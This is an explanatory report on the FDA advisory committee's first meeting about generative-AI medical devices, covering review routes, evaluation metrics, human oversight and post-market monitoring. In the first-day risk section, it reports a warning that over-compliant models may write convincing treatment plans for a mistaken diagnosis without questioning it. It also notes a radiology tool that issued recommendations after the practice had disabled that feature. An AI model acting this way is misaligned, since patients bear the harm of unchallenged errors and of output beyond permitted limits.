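# The FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee's first meeting, on generative AI medical devices (November 2024)

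## Why the FDA called the meeting and what it asked

On 20 and 21 November 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, held the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee. The committee's members are outside experts who advise the agency on software, wearable sensors, artificial intelligence (AI) and other digital health technologies. They met in Gaithersburg, Maryland, to discuss medical devices built on generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound.

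The FDA regulates a device according to what its maker intends it to do, and it reviews evidence before most devices that carry real risk go on sale. Generative AI fits this system badly because it can produce output its maker never planned for and can answer the same question in different ways. On the meeting's first day, Michelle Tarver, director of the agency's device center, said it was important to have the conversation now and not five years later, when the agency would be trying to manage the technology in retrospect (FDA, *Digital Health Advisory Committee Day 1 Conference*, transcript, 2024).

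The FDA generally follows its advisory committees' recommendations but is not legally required to, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2024).

### The committee and the notice of the meeting

The FDA announced the new committee on 11 October 2023 (McGuireWoods, *FDA Establishes and Solicits Nominations for Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2023). The formal notice, *Advisory Committee; Digital Health Committee; Establishment* (FDA, 2023), appeared in the Federal Register the next day. It provided for nine voting members, including the chair, with terms of up to four years, and said the committee would end after two years unless the FDA's commissioner renewed it. In the FDA's press release, Troy Tazbaz, who directed the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said the reason for the committee was that many digital health technologies are novel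 and change rapidly, and the agency had a duty to learn as much as it could while it worked out how to regulate them.

Fifteen people sat on the panel in Gaithersburg, according to the FDA's *Panel Roster* (2024). Ami Bhatt, a cardiologist and chief innovation officer of the American College of Cardiology, took the chair. The other voting members present were

- Jessica Jackson, a psychologist who founded a practice in Houston
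- Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist at Washington University in St. Louis
- Chevon Rariy, a physician and chief health officer of Oncology Care Partners
- Laura Stanley, a computer scientist at Montana State University
- Melissa Clarkson, who works on biomedical informatics at the University of Kentucky and served as consumer representative.

Diana Miller of the device maker Medtronic represented industry but had no vote. Eight temporary members, who also had no vote, filled the remaining seats. Six came from universities (Taxiarchis Botsis, Peter Elkin, Rita Kukafka, Pratik Shah, Apurv Soni and Jagdish Khubchandani), and two came from other parts of the federal health department (Steven Posnack and Thomas Radman).

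Ray Dorsey, Yaniv Kerem and Joyce Ho, three of the nine original members named in Fierce Healthcare's *FDA releases roster of digital health advisory committee*, are not on the meeting's roster. Ho was the only standing member with machine learning as a listed field, so some of the panel's knowledge of how generative models work came from people without a vote, such as Shah, who introduced himself as a specialist in generative AI.

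The FDA announced the meeting on 17 September 2024 in *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting; Establishment of a Public Docket* (2024), 89 Fed. Reg. 76119. The three topics were how to evaluate a generative device's performance before sale, how to manage its risks, and how to monitor its performance afterwards. The agency set aside time for the public to speak on both days and opened a docket, FDA-2024-N-3924, for written comments until 21 January 2025. Comments that arrived by 1 November went to the committee, and the FDA said it would consider later ones itself.

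### When software counts as a medical device

The FDA set out its thinking before the meeting in a 30-page executive summary, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). The summary's argument depends on a few points of device law.

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. The Act excludes some software, including programs for the administration of a health care facility and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. Whether a product is a device therefore depends largely on its intended use, which FDA regulations define as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labeling. Evidence of that intent includes their claims and advertising, the product's design and the circumstances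 of its distribution, so a label with modest claims does not by itself keep a product from being a device. The FDA used the term "GenAI-enabled device" for a product that meets the legal definition of a device and in which generative AI is integral to the output or function.

In practice, the FDA does not regulate every program that meets the definition of a device. A generative program that sends reminders to patients with a chronic disease may be a device, but the FDA may exercise enforcement discretion, choosing not to enforce the Act's requirements because the product poses little risk. The agency concentrates on software that could endanger a patient if it failed, such as a program that analyzes one patient's data and recommends a treatment.

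The FDA places every device in one of three classes, with stricter controls for higher risk. Class I devices, which pose the lowest risk, are subject to general controls, such as registration and problem reporting, and usually need no review before sale. The FDA adds special controls, which are requirements written for a specific type of device, to some class II devices. Class III devices are regulated most strictly.

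Makers of devices that do need review have three routes. A 510(k) notification is for a device of low to moderate risk that resembles one already legally on the market (the "predicate"). A De Novo request is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices. The agency explains in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* that a 510(k) review is comparative, while premarket approval requires an independent demonstration that the device is safe and effective.

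### What generative AI changes

Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, told the committee that the agency had approved its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and had since received about a thousand submissions for such devices. Most earlier medical AI finds patterns in data, for example to outline structures in a scan, sort images into categories or predict a patient's risk. The FDA considers these models generally reproducible, even when nobody can fully explain how they reach a result.

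A generative model also learns patterns from data, but developers build it to produce new content that resembles that data. Users can give it free text, images and laboratory values in combinations that nobody tried during development. Its output varies, sometimes by design, and a small change in the wording of a request can change the answer. Developers can adjust some of this variation through settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. The training data are often too large for developers to know everything in them, and material irrelevant to the medical question can influence the answer.

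These properties contribute to hallucination, the FDA's term for false content that a model generates because it is programmed to answer any prompt. The agency was most concerned about cases where false content looks authentic and a patient's care depends on accuracy.

Many generative products also rest on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The foundation model usually comes from a company other than the device maker, and that company does not generally offer it for medical use. The device maker may struggle to learn how the other company designed the model or what data went into it, and so may be unable to find or correct its biases. The FDA compared this to the older practice of using off-the-shelf software in a device. Under its guidance on that practice, a manufacturer gives up control over the software's life cycle but "still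 bears the responsibility for the continued safe and effective performance" of the device.

The foundation model may also change after the device is on sale. The FDA's glossary defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An unlocked model keeps learning from new data, so its answer to the same input may change over time. By the time of the meeting, the FDA had never authorized an AI-enabled device with an unlocked model. A language model can fail to meet the definition of locked even if its developer freezes every parameter so that it does not change with use, because the software picks its words partly by chance and can give different answers to the same input.

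### Two products that may outgrow their purpose

The FDA told the committee that it had difficulty deciding how to classify generative devices by risk and what evidence of safety and effectiveness to accept. Both of the FDA's worked examples concern classification.

One example is a program that summarizes a patient's conversation with a health professional. An accurate summary is documentation, and the FDA counts help with clinical documentation among the administrative uses of generative AI. But if the model hallucinates a diagnosis that nobody raised in the conversation, the program has supplied a diagnosis, which is a device function, even though its maker intended it only to record what people said.

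The other is a mobile app in which a user enters an herb and a drug to see whether the literature reports an interaction between them. The FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion for the ordinary version of this app. It reasoned that a version rebuilt on a generative model for the same intended use might, without sufficient control, find an interaction and then direct the patient to a different combination of herb and drug, which is a treatment recommendation and a new function. It might also give false information about the interaction.

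The agency was less sure how to treat apps that produce false information. Such an app "may still not meet the definition of a device", it wrote, but the use of generative AI might add risk to a product that would otherwise count as low-risk. The FDA was concerned about models that are "insufficiently controlled", but it did not say how much control is sufficient or how often a product can go beyond its stated purpose before that becomes a problem. A summarizer goes beyond its purpose whether it adds a diagnosis every week or once in a hundred thousand conversations. The FDA suggested that makers ask whether generative AI is the right tool at all, particularly for products meant to give people access to known information.

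### Why a generative device may fail the 510(k) comparison

A generative device with a clear and familiar purpose can still have trouble with the 510(k) route, the FDA's largest premarket program, because that route depends on similarity to an older device, called the predicate. The *510k Decision Making Flowchart* from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), a nonprofit, sets out the reviewers' decisions in order. For a generative device whose predicate has the same intended use but no generative AI, the decisions would run roughly as follows.

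1. Is the predicate legally on the market? Yes.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? Yes, by assumption.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? Probably not, since one generates new content and the other does not.
4. Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? The FDA thought it likely that they could, given the uncertainty that generative AI introduces.
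5. Are the test methods acceptable, and do the data show that the devices are substantially equivalent? Reviewers reach this point only if the answer to the previous question was no.

If the application fails at the fourth step, the FDA finds the device "not substantially equivalent", even if its test results are good, and the device automatically goes into class III. In its guidance on De Novo requests, the FDA explains that this happens to any new type of device, whatever its actual risk, because it has no predicate.

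A maker who believes the risk is low or moderate can then file a De Novo request asking the FDA to move the device into class I or II. Since 2012, makers have been able to do this without first failing a 510(k), according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*. The FDA could attach special controls to a class II device. The executive summary mentions monitoring the device once it is in use and a duty to notify if it does not perform as intended. A high-risk device would need premarket approval.

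The FDA described only what reviewers would probably find in one hypothetical case. It did not rule that every generative AI device must go through the longer review process.

### What would count as evidence

The FDA expected its existing tests, with additions, to work for some generative devices. It already knows how to evaluate software that helps doctors detect disease or decide which patients to see first. A maker can make a generative device easier to evaluate with those tests by restricting what users may enter and what the device may return, or by choosing a foundation model built for one subject. The existing methods may not fully evaluate a device whose inputs and outputs are both open-ended. Nobody can test every possible prompt, and a foundation model may have billions of parameters that its developer does not disclose.

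The executive summary therefore lists details the agency might want to see: settings such as temperature, the prompting strategies built into the device, the further training that adapted the model to its task, and how much a person controls the result. The agency also asks for information about the foundation model's own training "as reasonably as possible", wording that allows for makers who may be unable to get it.

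The FDA suggested that monitoring after sale might have to fill the gaps that testing before sale would leave. The phrase "total product lifecycle" in the meeting's title includes such monitoring, as it refers to oversight from a device's design through its sale to its performance in use. Califf told the committee that he had looked "far and wide" and did not believe any health system in the United States could validate an AI algorithm at work in its own clinics. He offered no data for this, but if he was right, hospitals were not yet equipped to help with the monitoring the FDA was considering.

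### The three questions

The FDA asked the committee three questions. The FDA's *Agenda* (2024) lists the first two under the first day and the third under the second day. The full wording is in the discussion questions the FDA (2024) published for the meeting.

1. **Evaluation before sale.** What information does the FDA need in order to judge a generative device, given that the foundation model will change and that little may be known about its training data? The agency asked separately about the description of the device, the evidence of its performance, the risks in how people use it and what they should be told, and the best measures of performance.
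2. **Risk management.** What new uses has generative AI opened up for medical devices, and what new controls do they call for? The FDA gave governance, training, feedback mechanisms and evaluation in real use as examples.
3. **Monitoring after sale.** How can anyone check that a device stays accurate as it adapts to new data, or that it works equally well at many sites with different patients? And what if the device sends queries to a consumer AI service that is not itself a medical device?

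In its third question, the FDA assumed that many generative devices would undergo "continuous adjustment" after deployment. It had not yet authorized any unlocked models, so the committee was partly advising on products that were not yet on the market. The FDA also cautioned that generative devices have such varied uses that a given point might not apply to all of them.

The FDA opened the executive summary with a disclaimer that the document was for discussion only, was neither draft nor final guidance, and was not intended to propose or carry out any change in how the agency regulates these devices.

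## The first day: judging a device before it is sold

Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner, opened the meeting by saying that clinicians around the country had told him the criteria for adopting AI were "almost purely financial". He feared that AI would raise profits while the nation's health kept getting worse, because financial return is much easier to measure than patients' outcomes. The FDA could do little about this in its reviews, because the law bars it from considering cost when it decides on a product.

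Califf also worried about testing itself. In the FDA's transcript, he warned that excellent results before sale "in no way should assure us" of performance in real life. He wanted hospitals to check AI products repeatedly on their own patients. His model was food safety, where farms follow federal rules even though the FDA does not have an inspector on every farm every day. No such system existed for AI, so the committee had to work out how much a maker could show before sale and what would have to wait until afterward.

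### Three ways to test a generative device

Aldo Badano, who directs the FDA division that studies imaging, diagnostics and software reliability, discussed the example of a device that writes a radiology report from a medical image. Reviewers can compare its report with a clinician's, but two good reports on the same scan may use quite different words. Badano described three ways to make the comparison.

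One way to judge a device before it is sold is with a benchmark, a standard set of cases with a fixed scoring method. Benchmarks are practical and let reviewers compare many models. However, they cover only some medical tasks, and developers can tune a model to do well on the benchmark at the expense of its performance on patients in a different clinic.

Reviewers can also ask experts to read the output and judge whether an error would harm a patient. An expert will notice a report that puts the disease in the right lung instead of the left, or has "fusion" instead of "effusion" (a build-up of fluid). A score based on how similar the wording is may miss both errors. But expert review is slow and expensive, and experts disagree.

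The newest approach uses another AI model as the evaluator. It can assess more outputs than human readers can, but people must first establish that it is reliable, and they still have to supervise it. Badano also warned of "inter-model leakage", when the evaluator and the device are too alike. If both learned from the same data, for instance, the evaluator might make the same mistake as the device and fail to catch it. The FDA's laboratories were developing an evaluator that works through a series of yes-or-no questions about a radiology report and counts each type of error.

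### Why matching words can miss the medical meaning

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University had worked since 2020 on automatic scores for AI-written radiology reports. His group began with BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many words and phrases two texts share. In a constructed example of the problem with BLEU, the finding is a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall.

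- **Radiologist's report:** There is no evidence of pneumothorax in the left lung.
- **Wrong draft:** There is evidence of pneumothorax in the left lung.
- **Correct draft:** The left pleural space contains no air.

The wrong draft leaves out one word, which reverses the finding, but every word in it also appears in the radiologist's report. It scores about 0.72 out of 1 on the standard BLEU formula, which compares single words and runs of two to four words. The correct draft scores 0 because it shares no run of three words with the report.

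Rajpurkar's group tried several fixes. BERTScore compares the meanings of words, so it can match "effusion" with "fluid collection", but it often treats "with" and "without" as similar. CheXbert, which the group built to detect a fixed list of conditions, handles negation but cannot tell a left-sided finding from a right-sided one. RadGraph-F1 extracts each finding from both reports, with its location and whether it is present, and compares the two sets. The group checked these scores against radiologists' ratings, and RadGraph-F1 matched the ratings most closely.

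RadCliQ combines the scores, weighting each so that the total comes as close as possible to the radiologists' ratings. The total matched those ratings better than any single score did. But a reviewer cannot see from one number what is wrong with a report. FineRadScore therefore identifies the lines someone would have to remove, change or add to correct the AI's draft, and grades how much each error matters to the patient.

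Grading by severity also changed the comparison between AI and human reports. By average error, 68% of AI reports and 69% of human reports had nothing worse than a clinically significant, non-emergency error. The group found a significant difference between the two when it compared the worst error in each report instead. Rajpurkar concluded that evaluators should examine worst cases as well as averages, which matters for any device whose rare failures are dangerous.

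For products with open-ended output, he suggested showing experts one report from the device and one from a human, then asking which they prefer and whether the difference would change the patient's care. A device could pass if its reports were at most an agreed margin worse than the human ones. Rita Kukafka of Columbia University pressed for clinical endpoints too, such as an improvement in patients' health. Preference is much quicker to measure, but experts can prefer a report that doesn't benefit the patient.

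Rajpurkar also criticized medical exam questions, then the main test of medical language models, because real patients don't provide a summary of their case and a list of possible answers. His group had one model play the patient while another asked the questions. The models asking the questions did much worse than when they received the whole case at once, largely because they failed to collect the relevant history.

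Rajpurkar expected significant progress on these methods within a year or two. His group published the simulated-patient test, CRAFT-MD, in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. A few months later, OpenAI released HealthBench, in which a language model grades answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria that 262 physicians wrote. HealthBench combines expert judgment with automatic scoring, but it depends on the model grading correctly, and neither test sets a pass mark for medical devices.

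### What a submission should contain

The FDA's first question was what it should ask makers for. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee wanted a submission to describe

- the intended use, the specific tasks and the setting in which people will use the device
- whether a human will check the output, and what expertise and training that person needs
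- the size, type and sources of the data behind the device, including patients' demographics
- the foundation model, the limits on the device's input and output, the ways it can fail, and whether the model is locked
- the protections for privacy and cybersecurity.

Makers could supply much of this on a standard data sheet or "model card". Thomas Radman of the National Institutes of Health reminded the committee that developers such as OpenAI do not disclose their training data, so the committee asked device makers to provide such information only "to the extent possible". As a more practical alternative, Pratik Shah of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that the FDA ask whether, in the maker's assessment, the foundation model had been trained on examples of the condition on the product's label. If it had not, reviewers should expect a higher risk of data drift.

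The committee first said that evidence of a diagnostic device's performance should include its sensitivity (the share of people with a disease whom it identifies) and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). Apurv Soni of UMass Chan Medical School defended these measures because clinicians already understand them. The committee then added other kinds of evidence that matter more for generative AI.

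**Hallucinations and other errors.** Makers should report how often errors occur and how severe they are. Taxiarchis Botsis of Johns Hopkins University said the older error counts may not be enough, because a conventional program that sorts cases into A and B can only confuse the two, whereas a generative one may return an unexpected third label. Kukafka added that hallucinations can be hard to spot, so the FDA may need to define how makers detect them. A poor detection method could miss errors and make the reported rate too low.

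**Repeatability.** Makers should show how much the output varies when the input stays the same. Radman noted that repeating the input can also help find hallucinations, since the parts of an answer that change between runs are more often false. This check would miss a mistake that the model repeats every time.

**Results by population and setting.** A device can score well overall and still perform poorly in small groups. Radman gave the example of a pathology model, mentioned earlier in the day, that sorts tumors into 108 types. If one of those cancers appears once in a thousand cases, a good overall score is little evidence that the model can recognize it.

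**Stress tests.** Troy Tazbaz of the FDA asked whether the agency should require makers to try to make their models fail. Chevon Rariy of Oncology Care Partners supported the idea and wanted tougher tests for devices that could cause more harm. Diana Miller of Medtronic, the industry representative, opposed a uniform requirement. Radman wanted an independent body to do the testing, because a model can learn any published test and a company should not check its own work.

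The committee advised that riskier devices should require more evidence. It did not name an acceptable rate of hallucinations or severe errors, and one figure could hardly have suited both a note-taking aid and a device that diagnoses cancer. The FDA therefore had a list of things to measure but little guidance on how good the results must be.

The committee also wanted each submission to include a plan for monitoring the device after sale, so that the FDA could review the plan before deciding whether to authorize the device. Such a plan matters most when the maker knows little about the foundation model. Noah Zimmerman of Tempus AI, a company that builds AI tools for clinicians and researchers, told the committee that industry could accept extra safeguards after sale in return for a clear path to market. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that committee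 members considered a central database for errors essential.

### What users and patients should be told

The committee agreed that it may be important for users to know when a device relies on generative AI, and for patients to know how such a device contributed to their care. A label on the output could inform both. Shah said labels would also let the hospital trace where AI entered a patient's care if a decision later proves wrong. Users may also need to know that the device can give a different answer next time. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist on the committee, added that the reasoning may change even when the answer stays the same.

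Speaking for the consumer group Public Citizen, Robert Steinbrook (2024) went further in *Testimony before the FDA’s Center for Devices and Radiological Health* and urged the FDA to require disclosure to patients and health professionals. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego said his health system disclosed the use of AI in its messages to patients, and that this practice inspired California's Assembly Bill 3030, which requires disclosure in health care communications.

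Disclosure does not determine how people will interpret the output. Melissa Clarkson of the University of Kentucky, the consumer representative, asked whether patients might give more weight to a chatbot that uses their name and seems to know all about them than to a doctor they have not seen for three years. She wanted studies of how people without clinical training understand such output. Miller cautioned that too much information can confuse people, so makers should write differently for patients and physicians. Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo asked for formal usability tests, in which observers watch people use the device. He said the FDA already called for usability testing but had never explained what it meant, and that some companies had only shown the product to a few customers.

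### Risk and human review

In response to the FDA's second question, on risk, the committee advised the agency to focus on possible harm to patients and to treat safety as a responsibility that makers, health systems and clinicians share. It was concerned that fluent, human-like output makes a device seem intelligent and so encourages people to rely on it too much. It also said that having a human in the loop, with enough training, is essential to safety. That safeguard is weaker when the person trusts the device too much.

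Michael Schlosser of HCA Healthcare, which runs 188 hospitals, showed how much depends on that check. HCA's nurses hand patients over to the next shift about 22 million times a year. If an AI tool wrote the handover notes and 1% contained an error, nurses would have to catch about 220,000 faulty notes. Schlosser gave six conditions for useful human review:

1. The software shows where its information came from, for example with citations.
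2. It marks statements that are uncertain.
3. The screen design draws the user into the review instead of inviting a quick click.
4. Users receive training in what the software can and cannot do.
5. The design helps people trust the output as much as it deserves and no more.
6. Users can report faults, and developers use the reports to improve the system.

HCA had applied these ideas to a handover tool it designed with Google, though the tool was not a medical device. Nurses rated its notes for accuracy, coverage, organization, conciseness and helpfulness, and early versions did poorly even with some of the best foundation models. Giving the model more freedom improved coverage but led to hallucinations, while holding it strictly to the facts led to omissions. The team kept the same foundation model and changed its instructions, its examples and the software around it until nurses rated more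 than 90% of the notes well for accuracy. Schlosser concluded that regulators should evaluate the whole system, including its users. The 90% figure came from a closely controlled trial in which nurses knew they were grading the notes, so it is weak evidence of how many errors a busy nurse would catch on an ordinary shift.

Other speakers doubted that people would check so carefully. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist at Washington University in St. Louis, admitted to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces. He thought it unrealistic to expect every clinician to study confidence scores during a busy day and asked whether auditors should do some of the checking. Rajpurkar's group had studied 227 radiologists and found that AI helped some far more than others. Experience, specialty and earlier use of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital cannot simply assign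 review to its senior staff. The next day, Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners presented more encouraging figures on radiologists' corrections.

Developers train language models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 1* (2024), Danielle Bitterman of Brigham and Women's Physician Organization warned that this training can make models overly compliant, which is dangerous when the result is medical misinformation. If a doctor asks for a treatment plan based on a mistaken diagnosis, an over-compliant model may write a convincing plan without questioning the diagnosis. Human review can then fail because the reviewer is the doctor who made the mistake. Tests that contain only well-posed questions would not reveal this problem, so a stress test should include requests that the device ought to challenge.

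Training was the most commonly suggested remedy. Maddox recalled that he had to complete a course before he could prescribe dofetilide, a risky heart drug, and suggested something similar for generative devices. This would let the FDA set conditions on a product without regulating the practice of medicine, which is outside its authority. Schlosser thought training was essential for clinicians but much harder to provide for patients, whose understanding varies widely. The committee said that clinician training is important but not necessarily sufficient. Teaching doctors that a model hallucinates doesn't give them more time to check each answer.

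### The dispute over review routes

Radman gave the committee an example of the problem with the 510(k) comparison. A generative device might be exactly as accurate as an older one but bring added risks, such as hallucinations and easy use for purposes the FDA never authorized. The agency would then have to decide whether to call the two equivalent or require the new device to be more accurate to make up for the risks.

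Keith Dreyer, chief data science officer at Mass General Brigham, doubted that equivalence tests were sufficient for generative AI and suggested validating devices case by case. He also criticized studies that compare doctors' performance with and without a device. He said they can cost millions of dollars and take years, so companies had concentrated on products that did not need them. Of about 900 authorized AI devices for imaging, only 13% were what he called high-risk but high-value products. Most of the others did simpler work, such as moving urgent scans up the queue. He proposed testing every device's accuracy on its own, then requiring validation in clinical use and continued monitoring, with stricter requirements for riskier devices. Soni objected the next day that comparisons are needed to learn whether a device improves care, and that newer study designs could make them faster.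 Dreyer accepted that some testing beyond the software's own accuracy was useful.

On the second day, Longhurst also asked the FDA to consider whether the 510(k) route was adequate for AI algorithms and whether the agency needed more authority to require transparent data on outcomes, according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024). Public Citizen, represented by Steinbrook, took the strictest position. It wanted the FDA to presume that some generative devices belong in class III, or to create new and more rigorous routes for them.

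Zimmerman saw no need for a new framework. He described generative AI as one more technology that devices use for particular purposes, and noted that the FDA had already authorized earlier AI-enabled devices by weighing technology and intended use together. A model that only extracts a patient's cancer stage from a record gives an answer that anyone can verify, so ordinary tests are enough. Zimmerman and Miller both warned that clinicians would not wait for the FDA. In a survey Zimmerman cited, one in five physicians already used ChatGPT for clinical tasks. Both speakers came from companies with an interest in a workable path to market, but their argument is persuasive because a general chatbot used in this way has had no device review.

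The two sides were closer than they sounded on the first device of a new kind, since existing law already puts such a device in class III by default. Their disagreement matters more for later devices. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, that device can serve as a predicate, and other makers can use the 510(k) route to show that theirs are equivalent. Zimmerman's argument for existing rules holds up well for narrow products, where reviewers can check equivalence directly. It is weaker for open-ended products, as he conceded when he called evaluating them a particular challenge. Two chatbots can do equally well on the same test but fail in different ways on questions the test did not include.

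Radman and Dreyer both mentioned a more radical proposal from Bakul Patel, a former FDA digital health official, to regulate generative AI more the way society regulates doctors, with repeated examinations. The FDA published its own competency proposal in 2026. But in November 2024 the committee did not choose among the routes. It advised the agency to keep its risk-based approach and said that risks specific to generative AI might require new controls and frameworks.

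## The second day: monitoring devices in use and handling changes in models

On the second morning, Jessica Paulsen, associate director for digital health in the FDA's device evaluation office, told the committee that the agency had authorized 950 AI-enabled devices by its latest count, from the summer of 2024. According to the transcript, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Day 2 Conference* (2024), none of them was generative, and none was adaptive, meaning able to keep learning in use. Much of the day's evidence came from radiology, where hospitals had used older kinds of AI for years and had begun to use generative tools that the FDA did not review.

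Paulsen offered two existing tools as starting points: special controls and predetermined change control plans.

### Special controls and the sepsis example

Sepsis ImmunoScore is software that estimates whether a patient has or is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It combines data from the patient's health record with laboratory tests and clinical assessments. The FDA reviewed it through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device. Reviewers worried that the software might be biased and that its input data might be poor or incomplete. One of the special controls they wrote in response requires makers to draw up and carry out a plan for managing the software's performance after sale. The requirement also applies to later makers of the same kind of software.

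The FDA could write a similar control for a generative device. Paulsen said it was an open question what a good monitoring plan for such a device would look like, and she asked the committee for help.

Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego wanted such plans to cover more than accuracy. He said that the FDA's first authorization of AI for sepsis, a few months earlier, rested on an analysis of past records and gave no evidence that patients did better. His own health system had studied deaths after it introduced a sepsis model and reported a 17% reduction across two emergency departments. The team had given up some of the model's accuracy so that warnings would come while doctors could still act on them, a change that would have looked like a decline to anyone monitoring accuracy alone.

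### How a change control plan works

A maker usually has to return to the FDA before it makes a significant change to a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews planned changes in advance, so the maker can make them without returning. In 2022, Congress clarified the FDA's authority to approve these plans for all types of devices. By the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorized them under all three review routes.

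For example, the maker of a program that drafts chest X-ray reports might expect to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner.

1. The maker describes the change in enough detail for the FDA to assess it. The description covers whether the update will be manual or automatic, and whether it will reach every hospital or only some.
2. The maker writes a protocol. This sets out where the new images will come from, how experts will establish the right answer for each one, how the retraining will work and what score the updated program must reach.
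3. The maker weighs the benefits and risks, such as the chance that the program will get worse at reading images from older scanners.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. After authorization, the maker retrains the program, runs the agreed tests and releases the update if it passes. It tells users what has changed and revises the labeling, but it does not need a new submission.

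The device must stay within its intended use, so the maker could not use this plan to add treatment recommendations. Diana Miller of Medtronic thought generative devices should start with changes within their intended use and leave any expansion of that use for later.

### When another company changes the model

All this depends on the maker knowing what will change, which it may not if its device is built on another company's foundation model. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) warned that a change in the foundation model's data could bias the device's performance or even affect its intended use. The maker cannot describe a change it does not know about, or test an update before release if the supplier has already released it.

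The terms of supply affect whether a device maker can test a new model before patients use it. If the supplier keeps the old version running, the device maker can test the new one against the agreed criteria and switch once it passes, and a change control plan could plausibly cover that. If the supplier replaces the model behind the same service without notice, patients may be using a changed device before its maker has tested it.

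Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham said some companies in radiology were building language models specifically for the field and could control them like any other device component. Others were adapting general models that were not intended for medicine and would keep changing. He said the companies adapting general models had an obligation to test them continuously, and he wanted a standing set of tests for this. Running the same cases repeatedly can reveal a change even when the supplier doesn't announce one, but it will miss a fault that affects only questions outside the set.

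Paulsen asked how specific a plan could be for an adaptive device, what limits could contain automatic updates, and how anyone would monitor a device that adapted differently at each hospital. She did not claim that the existing plans solved these problems.

### What radiologists caught in 3,000 reports

Nina Kottler, associate chief medical officer for clinical AI at Radiology Partners, gave the most detailed figures on errors in actual use. Radiology Partners is the largest radiology practice in the United States and interprets about a tenth of the country's medical images. Kottler presented a study of a generative tool that, she said, 40% of radiology practices used.

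A radiologist looked at the scan and dictated the findings. The tool used the dictated findings, not the images, to draft the "impression", the closing section of the report, where the referring doctor reads what the findings mean. The radiologist could then accept, edit or replace the draft. Kottler's team compared the drafts with the final versions in 3,000 reports from across the practice. A panel of expert radiologists judged whether each version was accurate and whether any error was clinically significant, meaning it would have affected the patient.

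The FDA's minutes give the error rate after review as 1% in one place and 0.5% in another. The transcript explains why. Per 1,000 reports, the results were roughly these:

| Stage | Reports with a clinically significant error |
|---|---:|
| AI draft, before review | 48 |
| AI error still there after review | 5 |
| New error, introduced when the radiologist dictated a correction | 5 |
| Final report, all errors | 10 |

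Kottler's main figure, a 90% improvement, counts only the AI's own errors, which fell from 48 to 5. The reduction that matters for the patient is from 48 to 10, or about 79%.

She objected to calling every error a hallucination, because the word does not tell a radiologist where to look. She sorted the errors into five types:

- **Numbers.** A radiologist dictated narrowings of 70%, 30% and 40% in three blood vessels, and the draft gave 70%, 40% and 40%. The tool also merged parts of two different dates.
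- **Side or site of the body.** When a radiologist mentioned a femur without saying which leg, the tool guessed, and guessed wrong. It filled in other missing details too, such as severity and size.
- **Recommendations.** The draft advised an MRI scan for a harmless finding, although the practice had switched off the tool's recommendation feature.
- **Missed findings.** The draft left out a swollen bladder that could have explained the patient's swollen kidneys.
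- **Other hallucinations.** The tool attributed fluid in a man's pelvis to a ruptured ovarian cyst. Elsewhere it denied that a test had taken place when the findings came from that test, and it listed one lung nodule twice.

Radiologists who know that the tool is weak on numbers can check the numbers first. Kottler concluded that the tool was useful but should not be used without an expert, and that makers should identify its typical errors before release so that hospitals can teach users about them.

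Kottler's employer used the tool, and her figures describe one product as it stood by November 2024. They also lack a comparison with impressions that radiologists wrote unaided, which Pratik Shah of the University of California, Irvine, asked for. Kottler said published estimates of radiologists' errors ran from 5% to 30%, and that in 1.7% of her reports the draft had repeated a mistake in the radiologist's own findings, which the radiologist then noticed. The study is good evidence that radiologists catch most of the tool's serious errors, but it cannot show whether reports became safer.

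Thomas Maddox, the cardiologist from St. Louis, asked what error rate would be acceptable where no radiologist was available. Kottler would not lower the standard, because a wrong figure for a narrowed artery can change a patient's treatment. Ami Bhatt, the chair, pointed out that patients in many parts of the country get no expert reading, so a tool that makes some errors might still be better than their current care.

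### Data drift and the cost of checking every hospital

A device can get worse even if its model stays the same, because of data drift, a change over time in the data the model receives. Dreyer had seen this when a technician changed the slice thickness on a CT scanner. Radiologists could read the new images without trouble, but the software began to report fractures that were not there.

A device's average accuracy can hide such a failure. Dreyer said that when overall accuracy slips from 92% to 91%, his team looks for a place where it has dropped from 95% to 5%, and typically finds one. A drop that large would lower the average by one point if it affected about one scan in 90.

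A device can also become less useful when circumstances change. In 2020, Longhurst's health system used AI to look for COVID pneumonia on chest X-rays. That summer, the tool changed a clinical decision for one patient in five, usually about whether to test for the virus. Once tests were available to everyone, the tool added little, and the health system turned it off by the end of the year.

Dreyer concluded that every hospital must validate a device on its own patients and then keep monitoring it, more often when the risk is higher. His hospitals ran a new product for 90 days to six months before relying on it. Each validation cost about $50,000, compared with $250,000 to $1 million to deploy a product. He complained that the roughly one thousand devices already authorized had no monitoring.

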